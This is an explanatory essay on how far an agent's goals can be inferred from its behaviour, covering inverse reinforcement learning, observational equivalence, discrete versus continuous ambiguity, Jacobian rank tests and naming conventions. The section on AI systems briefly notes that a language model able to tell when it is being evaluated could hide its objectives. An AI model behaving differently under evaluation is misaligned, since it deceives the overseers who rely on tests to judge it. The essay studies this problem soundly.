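# Discrete and continuous ambiguity when inferring an AI's goals from its behaviour

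## What behaviour can and cannot say about a goal

Goal inference means trying to work out what an agent wants to achieve from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a machine. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, lists some ordinary cases: a labour economist infers what workers value from the job offers they accept, a health researcher infers how physicians trade risk against benefit from the treatments they choose, and an engineer watches expert helicopter pilots to extract a goal that a computer can pursue. In each case, the observer has a record of choices but cannot directly see the goal behind them.

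Different goals can produce the same choices, in which case the observed behaviour is consistent with several candidate goals. How much this matters depends on whether the candidates are discrete or vary continuously, and on whether they differ in anything the observer wants to know.

### Where the problem comes from

Economists were the first to encounter this problem, which they named *identification*. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) traces the textbook case to Philip Wright, who pointed out in 1915 that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve, revealed by shifts in demand. Sales figures show only the points where supply and demand meet, and more than one pair of curves can pass through the same points. Formal definitions followed around 1950. By the late 1980s, economists were studying the same problem in decisions made over time, such as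 when to replace a bus engine.

In machine learning, Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998 as *inverse reinforcement learning*. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The inverse problem is to infer the reward from the behaviour. Part of the appeal was practical, since nobody knows how to write down a good reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, but many people can demonstrate both. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave early algorithms and found that a large set of rewards fits any observed behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy. The economists and the computer scientists worked separately for years, but Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that they had arrived at nearly the same mathematics.

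More recently, the observed agent has often been an AI system. Its developers choose the training data and the training signal, but any goals the system has arise during training and are not written down anywhere. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behaviour alone may not be enough to single out a language model's objectives, especially if the model can tell when someone is evaluating it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) is about predicting which actions an AI might take in a new environment when the observer does not fully know how it pictures the world.

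### From goals to behaviour

Most of the formal work uses a model called a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in some *state* and picks an action, then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s, and fully describes the agent's behaviour. A *reward function*, r(s, a), assigns a number to each action in each state, and formally models the agent's goal. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now.

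These ingredients combine into the value of an action:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

To get from values to behaviour, the observer needs an assumption about how the agent chooses. Three are in common use.

Under *optimal choice*, the agent always takes an action with the highest Q, and it values the next state at the highest Q available there. This is the simplest model and the most brittle. As Rawat and Rust note, it generally predicts one action in each state, whereas people in what looks like the same state do different things.

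*Boltzmann choice*, or noisy choice, lets the agent make mistakes, with costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

π(a|s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), where the sum runs over all available actions b

The number β measures reliability. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it approaches optimal choice. At β = 1, the agent is about 2.7 times as likely to choose an action worth one unit more than another. The Q values are the same as for the optimal agent, which is slightly odd because the agent often errs but plans as though it will never err again.

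The last model, choice with an *entropy bonus*, makes randomness part of the agent's goal. Entropy measures how spread out the agent's choices are. It is zero if the agent always does the same thing and largest if every action is equally likely. The agent maximises its reward plus 1/β times the entropy of its policy at each step. The solution has the same exponential form as Boltzmann choice, but it uses a "soft" Q that values the next state at (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s′, b)) instead of at the highest Q available there. Having more good actions to choose from therefore makes a state more valuable.

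Suppose door A leads to a room with one exit and door B leads to a room with ten. Every exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, and there is almost no discounting. An optimal agent is indifferent between the doors. A Boltzmann agent picks each door half the time. An agent with an entropy bonus picks door B about ten times as often as door A, whatever β is. An observer who saw that ten-to-one split and assumed Boltzmann choice would wrongly conclude that something in room B was worth more.

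Sometimes two explanations of how an agent chooses predict exactly the same behaviour. Economists usually assume that the agent chooses optimally, but that its payoffs include a random component that the agent sees and the observer does not. Kang proves that if this component follows a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the agent's predicted behaviour is identical to that of an agent with an entropy bonus, which rewards it for varying its choices. No number of recorded choices can therefore distinguish the two agents.

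### Running the map backwards

Each of these models maps a reward function, a discount factor and an environment to behaviour. Goal inference works backwards from behaviour to the goal. Rawat and Rust ask whether this map is invertible, meaning that each policy comes from a single set of preferences and beliefs, and without further assumptions it is not.

The noisy models make it easy to see what goes missing. Taking logarithms of the choice rule gives

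log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = β (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))

So an observer who knows β and the exact policy can recover how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good it is to be in that state, because that cancels out. For example, with ten states and four actions there are forty unknown rewards, but the policy provides only thirty independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one. Even if the observer knows the environment and the discount factor, they are ten numbers short, one for each state. This freedom is known as potential shaping, which adds an arbitrary amount to the agent's reward when it enters a state and subtracts it when it leaves.

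Even optimal behaviour is compatible with having no goal. Suppose a reward function pays 5 for every step, whatever the agent does. Every policy then earns the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the one the observer saw. This constant reward is the standard example of the degeneracy that Ng and Russell described, and it is hard to rule out. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer place the agent in a series of environments and watch what it does in each. The constant reward still fits everything the observer sees, because an indifferent agent can behave exactly like one with a goal. They conclude that no method can be guaranteed to recognise the indifferent agent without also misjudging some agents that do have goals, and they do not require their own algorithm to recognise it.

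The noisy models do rule out a constant reward. Under Boltzmann choice, an agent with this reward spreads its choices evenly over the available actions, so any steady preference counts against a constant reward. The same holds with an entropy bonus, as long as every state offers the same number of actions. The observer can therefore dismiss this trivial explanation, but only by assuming something about how the agent makes mistakes.

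### Ambiguity that more data does not remove

In terms borrowed from econometrics, two goals are *observationally equivalent* if they predict the same observations, however much data the observer collects. The *equivalence class* of a goal is the set of all goals observationally equivalent to it, under stated assumptions and a stated kind of data. A quantity is *identified* if it takes the same value for every goal in the class. In the noisy models with β known, the difference in Q between two actions in one state is identified, but the reward function is not.

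Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) describe the same idea as a partition in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A data source divides the space of all reward functions into groups, and every reward function in a group would have produced the same data. With unlimited data, a good learning method finds a reward function in the same group as the agent's actual one. Which member of the group it finds depends on the method, not on the agent.

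This ambiguity differs from the uncertainty that comes from a small sample, which shrinks as data accumulate. If an agent turns left on 14 of 20 occasions, the observer can estimate the probability of turning left roughly, and after 20,000 occasions very accurately. Lewbel separates the two problems by assuming the observer already knows everything that unlimited data of the available type could reveal, then asking whether that knowledge determines the answer. If it doesn't, collecting more data of the same type won't help.

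The phrase "of the available type" matters. Lewbel's example is an experiment run at various temperatures, which can never show what happens at a million degrees. Likewise, watching an agent in a second environment can split an equivalence class that no amount of footage from the first could split.

### Discrete and continuous ambiguity

Some equivalence classes consist of isolated points, so no small change to one candidate gives another. This is called a *discrete ambiguity*. For example, if identical twins lie in a cot without name tags, and a visitor knows that one is Ada and the other is Bea, two assignments of names fit everything the visitor can see, with nothing in between.

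Suppose a shopper knows that two items cost £10 together, but has lost the receipt. The total is identified, but the individual prices could be £3 and £7, £3.01 and £6.99, or any other split on the line of prices that add up to £10. This is a *continuous ambiguity*, in which the candidates form a curve, a surface or some larger family.

In Lewbel's mathematical version, the observer knows only that some function equals zero at an unknown number. If the function is a polynomial (and not zero everywhere), the number is one of finitely many roots. If the observer knows only that the function is continuous, it may be zero along a whole interval, and any point in that interval could be the unknown number. In well-behaved models, the rank of a matrix of derivatives is often enough to tell which case holds.

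Whether the ambiguity is discrete or continuous affects what it takes to resolve it. Lewbel mentions one of his own models in which two values of a coefficient fit the data, one positive and one negative, so an economist who knows the sign on other grounds can tell which value is correct. Similarly, one glimpse of a name tag is enough to tell the twins apart. A hint of that sort helps the shopper much less, because learning that the first item was the cheaper one still leaves every price below £5 possible for it.

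The shape of the ambiguity also depends on which goals the observer considers. Suppose a robot always drives to a corner that holds both a depot and a charger. If the observer assumes that the robot is going there for only one of them, the ambiguity is discrete. If the observer allows that the robot might care about both, in any proportion, the same journeys fit a continuous range of weightings.

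### Whether the ambiguity matters

Both discrete and continuous ambiguities can be either conventional or substantive. An ambiguity is *conventional* if the candidates agree on every question being asked. A rule for choosing one of them (a *naming convention*, or normalisation) then resolves the ambiguity without adding any claim about the agent. An ambiguity is *substantive* if the candidates disagree on at least one question being asked, which for goals is usually what the agent would do in other situations.

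| | Conventional | Substantive |
|---|---|---|
| **Discrete** | Two hidden goals, labelled A and B, whose labels could be swapped | The robot has one destination, either the depot or the charger |
| **Continuous** | An optimal agent's reward, counted in dollars, cents or any other unit | The robot cares about the depot and the charger in unknown proportion |

Both cases on the right come to a head when someone moves the charger across the room. Those on the left never do.

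The table gives no support for treating discrete ambiguity as harmless and continuous ambiguity as serious. An infinite family of candidate goals can differ only in choice of units, and a list of two can contain one goal that is safe and one that isn't.

The column an ambiguity belongs in can also depend on the question. Either assignment of names to the twins will do if the visitor only wants something to call them for the afternoon, but not if Ada is due an injection. The shopper doesn't need the separate prices unless one of the items is returned. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about rewards, arguing that ambiguity is harmless when every compatible reward function leads to the same outcome in the application at hand. So an observer who calls an ambiguity "just a convention" has to say for what purpose.

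The constant reward shows how easily different kinds of ambiguity get confused. Amin and Singh separate ambiguity that further environments can remove from ambiguity that is only a matter of representation, such as whether the reward is in dollars or cents. They put the constant reward in the second group because no experiment excludes it. But switching from dollars to cents leaves every prediction unchanged, whereas a constant reward gives no predictions. An agent that wants something may have behaved identically so far to one that wants nothing, but the difference matters to anyone deciding what to let the agent do next.

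## Testing whether the ambiguity is discrete or continuous

An observer who has found one goal that fits the data can't tell from that goal alone whether the others that fit are right beside it or far away. Economists developed a standard procedure for finding out, which engineers and biologists now also use. The observer writes each observable quantity as a function of the unknown parts of the goal, compares the number of unknowns with the number of independent equations, computes the rank of a matrix of derivatives, and then searches elsewhere for separate solutions.

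A small example can illustrate all four steps. Suppose an agent pursues goal 1 in a fraction w = 0.7 of episodes and goal 2 in the rest. It chooses "left" with probability p = 0.9 under goal 1 and q = 0.2 under goal 2. It keeps the same goal for a whole episode, and its choices are independent given the goal. The observer knows this set-up but not the values of w, p and q, and sees the agent's choices but not its goal.

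### Writing down and counting

If the agent makes one choice per episode, unlimited data reveal only how often it goes left:

m₁ = wp + (1 − w)q = 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69

One equation in three unknowns leaves a two-dimensional family of solutions. These include a single-goal agent that goes left 69% of the time and a two-goal agent that always goes left under one goal and never under the other.

With two choices per episode, the observer also learns how often both are left:

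m₂ = wp² + (1 − w)q² = 0.579

The other outcomes add no information, because left-then-right and right-then-left are equally common, and m₁ and m₂ determine their frequency. With two equations and three unknowns, the possible solutions form a curve. A third choice per episode adds m₃ = wp³ + (1 − w)q³ = 0.513, which gives as many equations as unknowns. Calculating m₂ and m₃ requires a log that shows which choices came from the same episode. A shuffled log gives only m₁ = 0.69.

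The count includes only independent quantities, so extra data points don't necessarily raise it. *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (Loman, Browning and Baker, 2026) gives an example with two interacting variables and four unknown rates, a, b, c and d, where the observer can measure only one of the variables. A recording of any length determines only two numbers, a + d and ad − bc. An observer who learned d from another source could work out a and the product bc, but not b or c individually.

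Having fewer equations than unknowns is good evidence that an ambiguity is continuous, but having more doesn't show that it is discrete. *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) describes an example from the statistician Leo Goodman with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no observations. This corresponds to an agent with three goals making four different binary choices. The model has 14 unknowns and 15 equations, one for each independent frequency. But the frequencies it can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so the unknowns can vary along a curve without changing the frequencies.

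### The rank test

The next step is to ask how each observable quantity would change if the observer nudged each unknown slightly. The answers form a matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian. For the example, it is:

| | Nudge w | Nudge p | Nudge q |
|---|---|---|---|
| **m₁** | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| **m₂** | 0.770 | 1.260 | 0.120 |
| **m₃** | 0.721 | 1.701 | 0.036 |

The rank of the matrix is the number of linearly independent columns. If the rank equals the number of unknowns, every small change to the unknowns changes something observable, so any ambiguity must be discrete. If the rank is k less than the number of unknowns, and stays the same at all nearby points, the equivalent goals form a k-dimensional family.

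One choice per episode gives only the top row, which has rank 1. Two choices give the top two rows and rank 2, so the unknowns can still change in one direction without affecting m₁ or m₂. In a straight-line approximation, if w falls by 0.1 along this direction, p rises by 0.05 and q by about 0.117. The exact solution at w = 0.6 has p ≈ 0.952 and q ≈ 0.297. It gives the same m₁ (0.690) and m₂ (0.579) as the true values, but an m₃ of 0.528 instead of 0.513. So three-choice episodes can tell these two agents apart, but no number of two-choice episodes can.

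Probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1, so the curve runs only from w ≈ 0.517, where p reaches 1, to w ≈ 0.822, where q reaches 0. An observer with unlimited two-choice data would therefore know that the agent pursues its more left-leaning goal in between 52% and 82% of episodes. Swapping the names of the goals gives a second, mirror-image curve that doesn't touch the first. The ambiguity is continuous along each curve and discrete between them, and an observer needs to look for both kinds.

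The test relies on a theorem from economics that Rothenberg proved in *Identification in Parametric Models* (1971). Under weak regularity conditions, the unknowns are locally identified exactly when the *information matrix* is non-singular. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) describe this matrix as a measure of how sensitive the distribution of the data is to small changes in the unknowns. To compute each entry, we take the derivatives of the log-probability of the data with respect to two of the unknowns, multiply them and average over the possible data. The matrix is singular if some combination of small changes to the unknowns leaves the probability of every outcome the same, to a first approximation. If there are finitely many outcomes, each with nonzero probability, the matrix is non-singular exactly when the Jacobian of the outcome probabilities has full rank.

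The test requires the rank to be constant in some neighbourhood of the point, as the online notes *Rothenberg (1971)* explain. Suppose the only observable quantity is θ³ and the true θ is 0. The derivative there is zero, so the test fails, even though no other value of θ gives the same observation. A failure at one isolated point is therefore inconclusive, and the observer should repeat the calculation at nearby points.

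### Local, global and generic identification

Rothenberg's theorem concerns *local identification*. The unknowns are locally identified if no other value in some neighbourhood of the true one is observationally equivalent to it, and *globally identified* if no other value anywhere is. The ambiguity is discrete when the unknowns are locally but not globally identified, and continuous when they are not even locally identified.

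Either property can also hold *generically*, meaning at every value except those in a set of zero volume. A true value drawn at random from a continuous distribution would have zero probability of landing in that set.

Generic identification is easy to check, even though the observer doesn't know the true values and so can't evaluate the Jacobian there. In models built from polynomials, as in the example, a Jacobian that has full rank at one point has full rank almost everywhere. *Generic local identifiability for ODE inverse problems from discrete observations* (2024) proves a result of this kind for a class of differential equations. Alsammani (2026), in *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, describes a method that computes the rank at a random point.

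### Searching for distant solutions

Passing the rank test doesn't rule out other solutions, because derivatives describe a function only near a point. If an observer knows only that x² = 4, the derivative of x² at x = 2 is 4, which is nonzero, but x = −2 also fits. Similarly, in the two-goal example with three choices per episode, the determinant of the Jacobian is w(1 − w)(p − q)⁴, up to sign, or about 0.05 in size. Swapping the goals doesn't change its size, so the test passes at both solutions, but passing at one doesn't reveal the other.

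Here, algebra can settle how many solutions there are. Let s = p + q and t = pq, so that p and q are the two roots of x² − sx + t = 0. It follows that

m₂ = s m₁ − t and m₃ = s m₂ − t m₁

These two linear equations have the single solution s = 1.1 and t = 0.18. The roots of x² − 1.1x + 0.18 = 0 are 0.9 and 0.2, and m₁ then gives the weight. The observer can choose only which root to call p, so there are exactly two solutions, and they differ only by a swap of names. The next section covers how to choose between them.

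Distant solutions aren't always harmless. Engineers who study networks of linked signals had wondered whether passing the derivative test almost everywhere would guarantee a unique answer when they could excite only some nodes and measure only some. An earlier, restricted search had found no counterexamples with up to five unknown links. *Generic Local Identifiability Does Not Imply Generic Global Identifiability in Linear Networks* (Hansson, 2026) gives one with nine. The network has two rings of three nodes each, running in opposite directions, with three links from the first ring to the second. The engineer sends signals into the first ring and measures the second. If every link within the rings has strength −0.5 and every link between them has strength 1, the measurements are identical to those from a network with strengths −2 and 4. For almost all values of the nine unknowns, there are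 exactly two solutions, and they differ in the strength of every link.

A stability limit might rule out the second network in that pair, because signals grow as they travel round its rings. But in Hansson's larger network, which has twelve nodes and 42 unknowns, some regions of parameter values have two solutions that both meet any stability limit of this kind, however strict. For other parameter values in the same model, only one solution meets the limit. The number of solutions can therefore depend on the true values as well as on the form of the model.

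In most models of any size, the algebra is too hard, so the observer has to search numerically, running an optimiser from many different starting points and checking whether it reaches different solutions that fit equally well. Allman and colleagues point out that this is reliable only if the observer already knows that there are finitely many solutions, which is a reason to do the rank test first. Even if the search finds no second solution, there could still be one in a region where no run started. Proving global identification requires stronger conditions than Rothenberg's local theorem, so the observer often has to settle for a thorough search.

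### How many choices are enough

The increase from two choices to three in the example follows a general pattern. If the agent faces the same binary choice repeatedly and has K goals, each with its own probability of going left, then 2K − 1 choices per episode are necessary and sufficient to recover everything except the goals' names. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) credits this result to the statistician W. R. Blischke, who published it in 1964. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies it to a language model that classifies the same item several times. There, the hidden state is the correct answer, yes or no, and the researcher needs at least three judgments per item to recover the error rates.

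Allman and colleagues treat the more general case, in which the observations can differ from one another. Their model has r hidden classes and several observed variables that are independent given the class. It fits an agent that makes choices in several different situations while its goal, the hidden class, stays fixed. They start from a theorem by Joseph Kruskal about three observations. For each observation, write down one list of outcome probabilities per goal, and let I be the largest number such that every set of I lists is linearly independent. If the three values of I add up to at least 2r + 2, the observer can recover all the probabilities and weights, except for which goal has which name. In the two-goal example, the lists (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) are linearly independent, so I is 2 for each choice. The total is 6, which is the minimum the theorem allows for two goals.

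Allman and colleagues handle more than three observations by dividing them into three groups and treating each group as one observation with many possible outcomes. Suppose the agent has four goals and makes five binary choices in different situations. Groups of two, two and one choices have 4, 4 and 2 possible outcomes, which add up to 10, just enough for four goals. In general, 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 binary choices are enough for r goals for almost all parameter values, where the brackets mean rounding up.

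| Number of goals | Choices needed, same situation every time | Choices that suffice, different situations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 8 | 15 | 7 |

So when there are more than a few goals, varying the situation provides the same information much more efficiently than repeating it.

Allman and colleagues also cover hidden Markov models, which could describe an agent that changes goals mid-episode. If each choice is binary and the switching probabilities are constant, 2r − 1 consecutive choices are generically enough. So the assumption that the agent keeps one goal per episode matters less than it seems to, provided that the observer models the switching.

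These results are for an observer who knows nothing about how each goal would lead the agent to behave. Any such knowledge leaves fewer unknowns. If the observer in the example knew that p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, a single choice per episode would be enough to work out that w = 0.7. *A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026) takes this approach to people choosing between lotteries. The model has twelve fixed rules, such as comparing the most likely outcomes, and each rule's recommendation is known in advance. The unknowns are how much weight people put on each rule and how the weights change with the features of the lotteries. The weights can be inferred from lotteries on which some rules change which option they recommend, and Seror found that a dataset of thousands of lotteries had enough of these to identify the model.

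Even rough knowledge of how different types of agent choose can help an analyst infer the share of each type. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the analyst knows only which options each type might choose, not how often; for example, a vegan never orders steak. The types can be different people or different states of one decision maker, so they can also represent an agent's goals. When the analyst observes a single choice occasion and the choice probabilities are held fixed, the shares are generically identified exactly when every type can be paired with a different option that it might choose. If no such pairing exists, the shares are not identified for any values of the probabilities.

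Kops and colleagues use three occasions to recover the choice probabilities as well, and note that two would not be enough. They score each occasion by the largest number v such that every group of v types has a pairing of this kind. If the scores total at least 2r + 2, which is 8 for three types, the shares and the probabilities are both generically identified, up to a swap of the types' names. An occasion on which two of the three types always pick the same option scores only 1, so the total is 7 even if the other two occasions score the maximum of 3. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so identification may still be possible when the total falls short. The condition still suggests that a test is wasted if the goals the observer wants to separate lead to the same choice.

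### Peaks and ridges

An observer often first notices the ambiguity in the output of a fitting program. The *likelihood* of a candidate goal is the probability of the observed data if the AI has that goal. When likelihood is plotted as height over the space of candidate goals, a discrete ambiguity appears as several peaks of equal height, and a continuous one as a flat ridge.

An optimiser climbs whichever peak it starts near. *A Parameterization-Invariant DIC* (Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh, 2026) explains that maximum likelihood methods usually converge to just one of the equivalent points. The output then looks normal, with a single answer and possibly narrow error bars, and doesn't show that another peak exists. Ridges are easier to notice because they tend to cause convergence problems.

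Bayesian methods, which sample candidates in proportion to their plausibility, have the opposite weakness. The sampler can jump between peaks, which makes the average of its samples meaningless. In the example, averaging the two solutions equally gives a weight of 0.5 and a probability of 0.55 for both goals. That agent would go left 55% of the time, but the real one goes left 69% of the time. On a ridge, the samples stay spread out however much data is collected. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) shows this for a mixture of two binomial distributions, the same model as the two-goal agent. With two trials per observation, the candidates don't settle around the true values, and the problem "goes far beyond label switching".

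The observer's prior beliefs then determine which point on the ridge the observer chooses. Clifton (2021), in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, gives an example from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a pot of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. The responder turns down unfair offers because of a dislike of unfairness (F) and the hope of better offers in later games (I). The responder's choices depend only on F + I, so the Jacobian has two identical columns, and every pair of values with the same sum fits the choices equally well.

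Now suppose that the true values are F = 0.15 and I = 0.05, but the proposer is 90% confident that they are the other way round. No record of past games will shift that confidence. In a game that both players know is their last, only F matters. Offering just over 5% of the pot has an expected payoff of about 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, slightly better than the 0.85 from a safe offer of 15%. The proposer therefore makes the low offer, the responder refuses, and both get nothing.

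### Weak identification and exceptional points

The rank test gives a yes or no, but real data can fall in between. Suppose the two goals lead to similar behaviour, with p = 0.55 and q = 0.45. The determinant drops from about 0.05 to about 0.00002. It isn't zero, so three choices per episode still identify everything up to a swap. But it takes far more data to tell w = 0.7 from the candidate with w = 0.6 that matches the first two moments. The difference reaches two standard errors after about 140 episodes with the original probabilities, and after about 30 million with the similar ones.

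In *weak identification*, the ambiguity is formally discrete, but the likelihood has a ridge so nearly flat that no realistic amount of data will locate its highest point. Biologists call this a failure of practical, as opposed to structural, identifiability. It shows up as an eigenvalue of the information matrix close to zero, or equivalently a tiny singular value of the suitably scaled Jacobian. *Multi-Threshold Sampling* (2026) reports a model in which every sampled Jacobian had full rank, but the smallest singular values were around 10⁻⁹. It also reports searches that found widely separated parameter values with very similar outputs. There is no universal cutoff for "close to zero", partly because these numbers change with the units of the unknowns. It is more informative to calculate how many episodes it would take to distinguish two candidates that the observer cares about.

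Another weakness of generic results is that the observer can be working at the exceptional points. According to the table above, five choices in different situations are enough to rule out continuous ambiguity with four goals. If an experimenter repeats one situation five times, there are seven unknowns and only five independent frequencies, so the ambiguity is continuous. Sets of five identical situations have zero volume among all possible sets of five, but experimenters often repeat the same test. Allman and colleagues warn more generally that restricting a model to special values can place it entirely inside the exceptional set.

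Randomisation can have the same effect. For example, some robots might head for a charger and others for a depot on the opposite side of the room. The experimenter tosses a fair coin in each episode to decide which side the charger is on, and logs only whether the robot went left or right. Both kinds of robot go left half the time, so the log contains no information about how many there are of each. Kops and colleagues analyse a case with this structure, in which the shares can be identified unless the coin is exactly fair. Recording which side the charger was on would fix the problem.

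The most important exception is an agent that has only one goal. If the observer fits the two-goal model to its behaviour, the matching candidates include those with two identical goals and any weight, and those with zero weight on the second goal, which can then be anything. Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh call these merged and empty classes. In both cases the determinant is zero, and the ambiguity is continuous however many choices the agent makes per episode. Allman and colleagues avoid this problem in their theorems by assuming that the number of classes is known, but an observer studying an unfamiliar system may well be trying to find out whether it has a second goal.

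## Deciding whether a naming convention settles the matter

The two descriptions that fit the two-goal agent differ only in which goal is called goal 1. To write down a result, an observer has to pick one description, usually by a rule such as "call the more left-leaning goal goal 1".

### The test

A naming convention is harmless for a question if and only if every goal in the equivalence class gives the same answer. For example, under both descriptions the agent goes left 69% of the time and pursues its more left-leaning goal in 70% of episodes. But the weight of goal 1 is 0.7 under one description and 0.3 under the other, so the naming rule determines which weight we report.

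Asking whether a naming convention settles the matter is the same as asking whether the answer is identified. This is easy to forget in practice, because once a researcher has imposed a convention, the software prints a single number for every quantity, identified or not. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) sets out a general theory of when such numbers are meaningful.

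Gao's model includes both the equations and every assumption about the unknowns. Two sets of values for the unknowns are *modelling equivalent* if a one-to-one transformation turns one into the other and leaves the whole model intact. This is stricter than economists' usual definition of observational equivalence, which requires only that the data look the same.

Gao illustrates the difference with a model of friendship. Two people become friends if their similarity plus their two levels of sociability exceeds a random threshold. Suppose a researcher, meaning only to choose a zero point, subtracts Ann's sociability from everyone's and lowers every threshold by twice that amount. The predicted friendships stay exactly the same. But the change breaks the model's assumption that people's sociabilities are independent random draws, because Ann's is now always zero and everyone else's contains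 a common term.

For the same reason, redescribing an agent with an entropy bonus as one with hidden random payoffs isn't a normalisation in Gao's sense. It keeps the predicted choices the same but changes an assumption about the agent.

Modelling equivalence divides the possible values into groups, and a normalisation picks exactly one member of each group. Gao proves that if the answer to a question varies within some group, there are true values for which no amount of data can determine the answer. Gao also proves that a normalisation never changes the set of answers that the data allow. If a number becomes unique only after the researcher normalises, they have changed the question, for example from "What is the weight of goal 1?" to "What is the weight of the goal labelled goal 1 under my rule?"

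An answer that is constant within each group can still be unidentified for other reasons. One example is the robot that always drives to a corner with both a depot and a charger. Multiplying its reward by ten changes neither its behaviour in any room nor the ratio of the two weights, so the ratio passes Gao's test for that transformation. But changing the ratio also leaves its behaviour unchanged in the one room where anyone has watched it. The observer therefore has to check that the answer is constant across the whole equivalence class, not just the part that a known symmetry generates.

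### Units and zero points

Gao's simplest example is the weather. If the temperature rises from 1°C to 11°C, it has gone up by 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in Kelvin. The physical change is the same, but the percentages differ because each scale has its zero at a different temperature.

Inferred goals have the same problem. Suppose a courier robot accepts a job whenever

−1 + 0.5 × pay − 0.25 × distance

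is at least as large as a random noise term. For a job 4 km away, raising the pay from £6 to £10 raises the robot's utility from 1 to 3, or by 200%. If the observer adds 9 to both the utility and the noise, the robot makes all the same decisions, but now its utility goes from 10 to 12, a rise of 20%. So "the robot values this job three times as much" has no content. By contrast, the robot will travel an extra 2 km for an extra £1 however the observer sets the scale and the zero point. The probability that it accepts a given job doesn't depend on them either. Gao recommends asking about quantities like these, and regards those written directly in terms of observable behaviour as the safest.

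Gao treats the shape of the noise distribution, such as normal or logistic, as a substantive assumption, and only the location and scale within the chosen family can be normalised.

Even a choice of scale isn't always arbitrary. Lewbel describes a survey that asks people whether they would pay more than a stated price for a product. A researcher who only wants to predict the answers can rescale the coefficients at will. But setting the scale by convention gives a wrong answer if the researcher wants to know how many dollars people would pay, because the prices in the survey already supply the unit.

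A convention can also become an assumption if a researcher applies it repeatedly. Gao discusses studies of how children's skills develop, in which economists fixed the scale of "skill" again in each period. This is harmless if the model allows any relationship between one period's skill and the next. But some standard models already tie the scales together, so fixing them again restricts how skills can grow and can bias the estimates. An observer who fits a noisy-choice model to an AI at several points in training could make the same mistake. The observer can set the size of the reward to 1 each time if the reliability β is free to change, but setting β to 1 as well assumes that the AI's choices never become more consistent.

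### Scale, label and economic restrictions

In *Inference Based on Scale, Label, and Economic Restrictions*, Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Waggoner (2026) show how to separate the harmless parts of a restriction from the rest. They work with a structural vector autoregression (SVAR) model. Each quarter, variables such as interest rates and output are higher or lower than past data would predict. The model treats these surprises as the combined effect of hidden, independent shocks, such as an unexpected decision by the central bank. Economists can learn from the data how large the surprises are and how they move together, but not what the shocks were.

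A case with two variables is enough to show what can go wrong. Let each column of a matrix L give the immediate effects of one shock, with the interest rate in the top row and output in the bottom row:

L = (2, 0; 1, 1)

Shock 1 raises the interest rate by 2 and output by 1, and shock 2 raises only output. If both shocks have a variance of 1, the covariance matrix of the surprises is

Σ = L Lᵀ = (4, 2; 2, 2)

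Unlimited data would reveal Σ, but many other matrices also give this Σ. Let R be a rotation matrix,

R = (cos θ, −sin θ; sin θ, cos θ)

Because R Rᵀ is the identity matrix, (LR)(LR)ᵀ = L Lᵀ = Σ for every angle θ. After the rotation, shock 1 moves the interest rate by 2 cos θ and output by cos θ + sin θ. The table compares two rotations with two simpler changes, and all four fit the data perfectly.

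| Change | Effect of shock 1 (rate, output) | Effect of shock 2 (rate, output) | Output change per point on the rate, shock 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| Flip the sign of shock 1 | (−2, −1) | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| Halve the effects of shock 1 and double its standard deviation | (1, 0.5) | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| Rotate by 45° | (1.41, 1.41) | (−1.41, 0) | 1 |
| Rotate by −60° | (1, −0.37) | (1.73, 1.37) | −0.37 |

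Suppose we want to know how much output changes for each point that shock 1 adds to the interest rate. Flipping the shock's sign doesn't change the answer, so the sign ambiguity is discrete and conventional. Rescaling the shock doesn't change the answer either, but the scale can vary smoothly, so the scale ambiguity is continuous and conventional. The rotations also vary smoothly, but they change the answer and can reverse its sign, so the rotation ambiguity is continuous and substantive.

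Arias and colleagues call restrictions on these three kinds of freedom *scale*, *label* and *economic* restrictions. A scale restriction fixes units but not signs, and a label restriction fixes signs but not units. An economic restriction is unaffected by changes in either, and it can rule out some rotations. They prove that any restriction can be split into these three parts if it doesn't make the sign depend on the scale, though the split isn't always unique.

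For example, an economist might require a positive demand shock to raise both price and quantity. Only the economic claim, that the shock moves price and quantity in the same direction, could be false. Calling the upward version "positive" is a naming convention.

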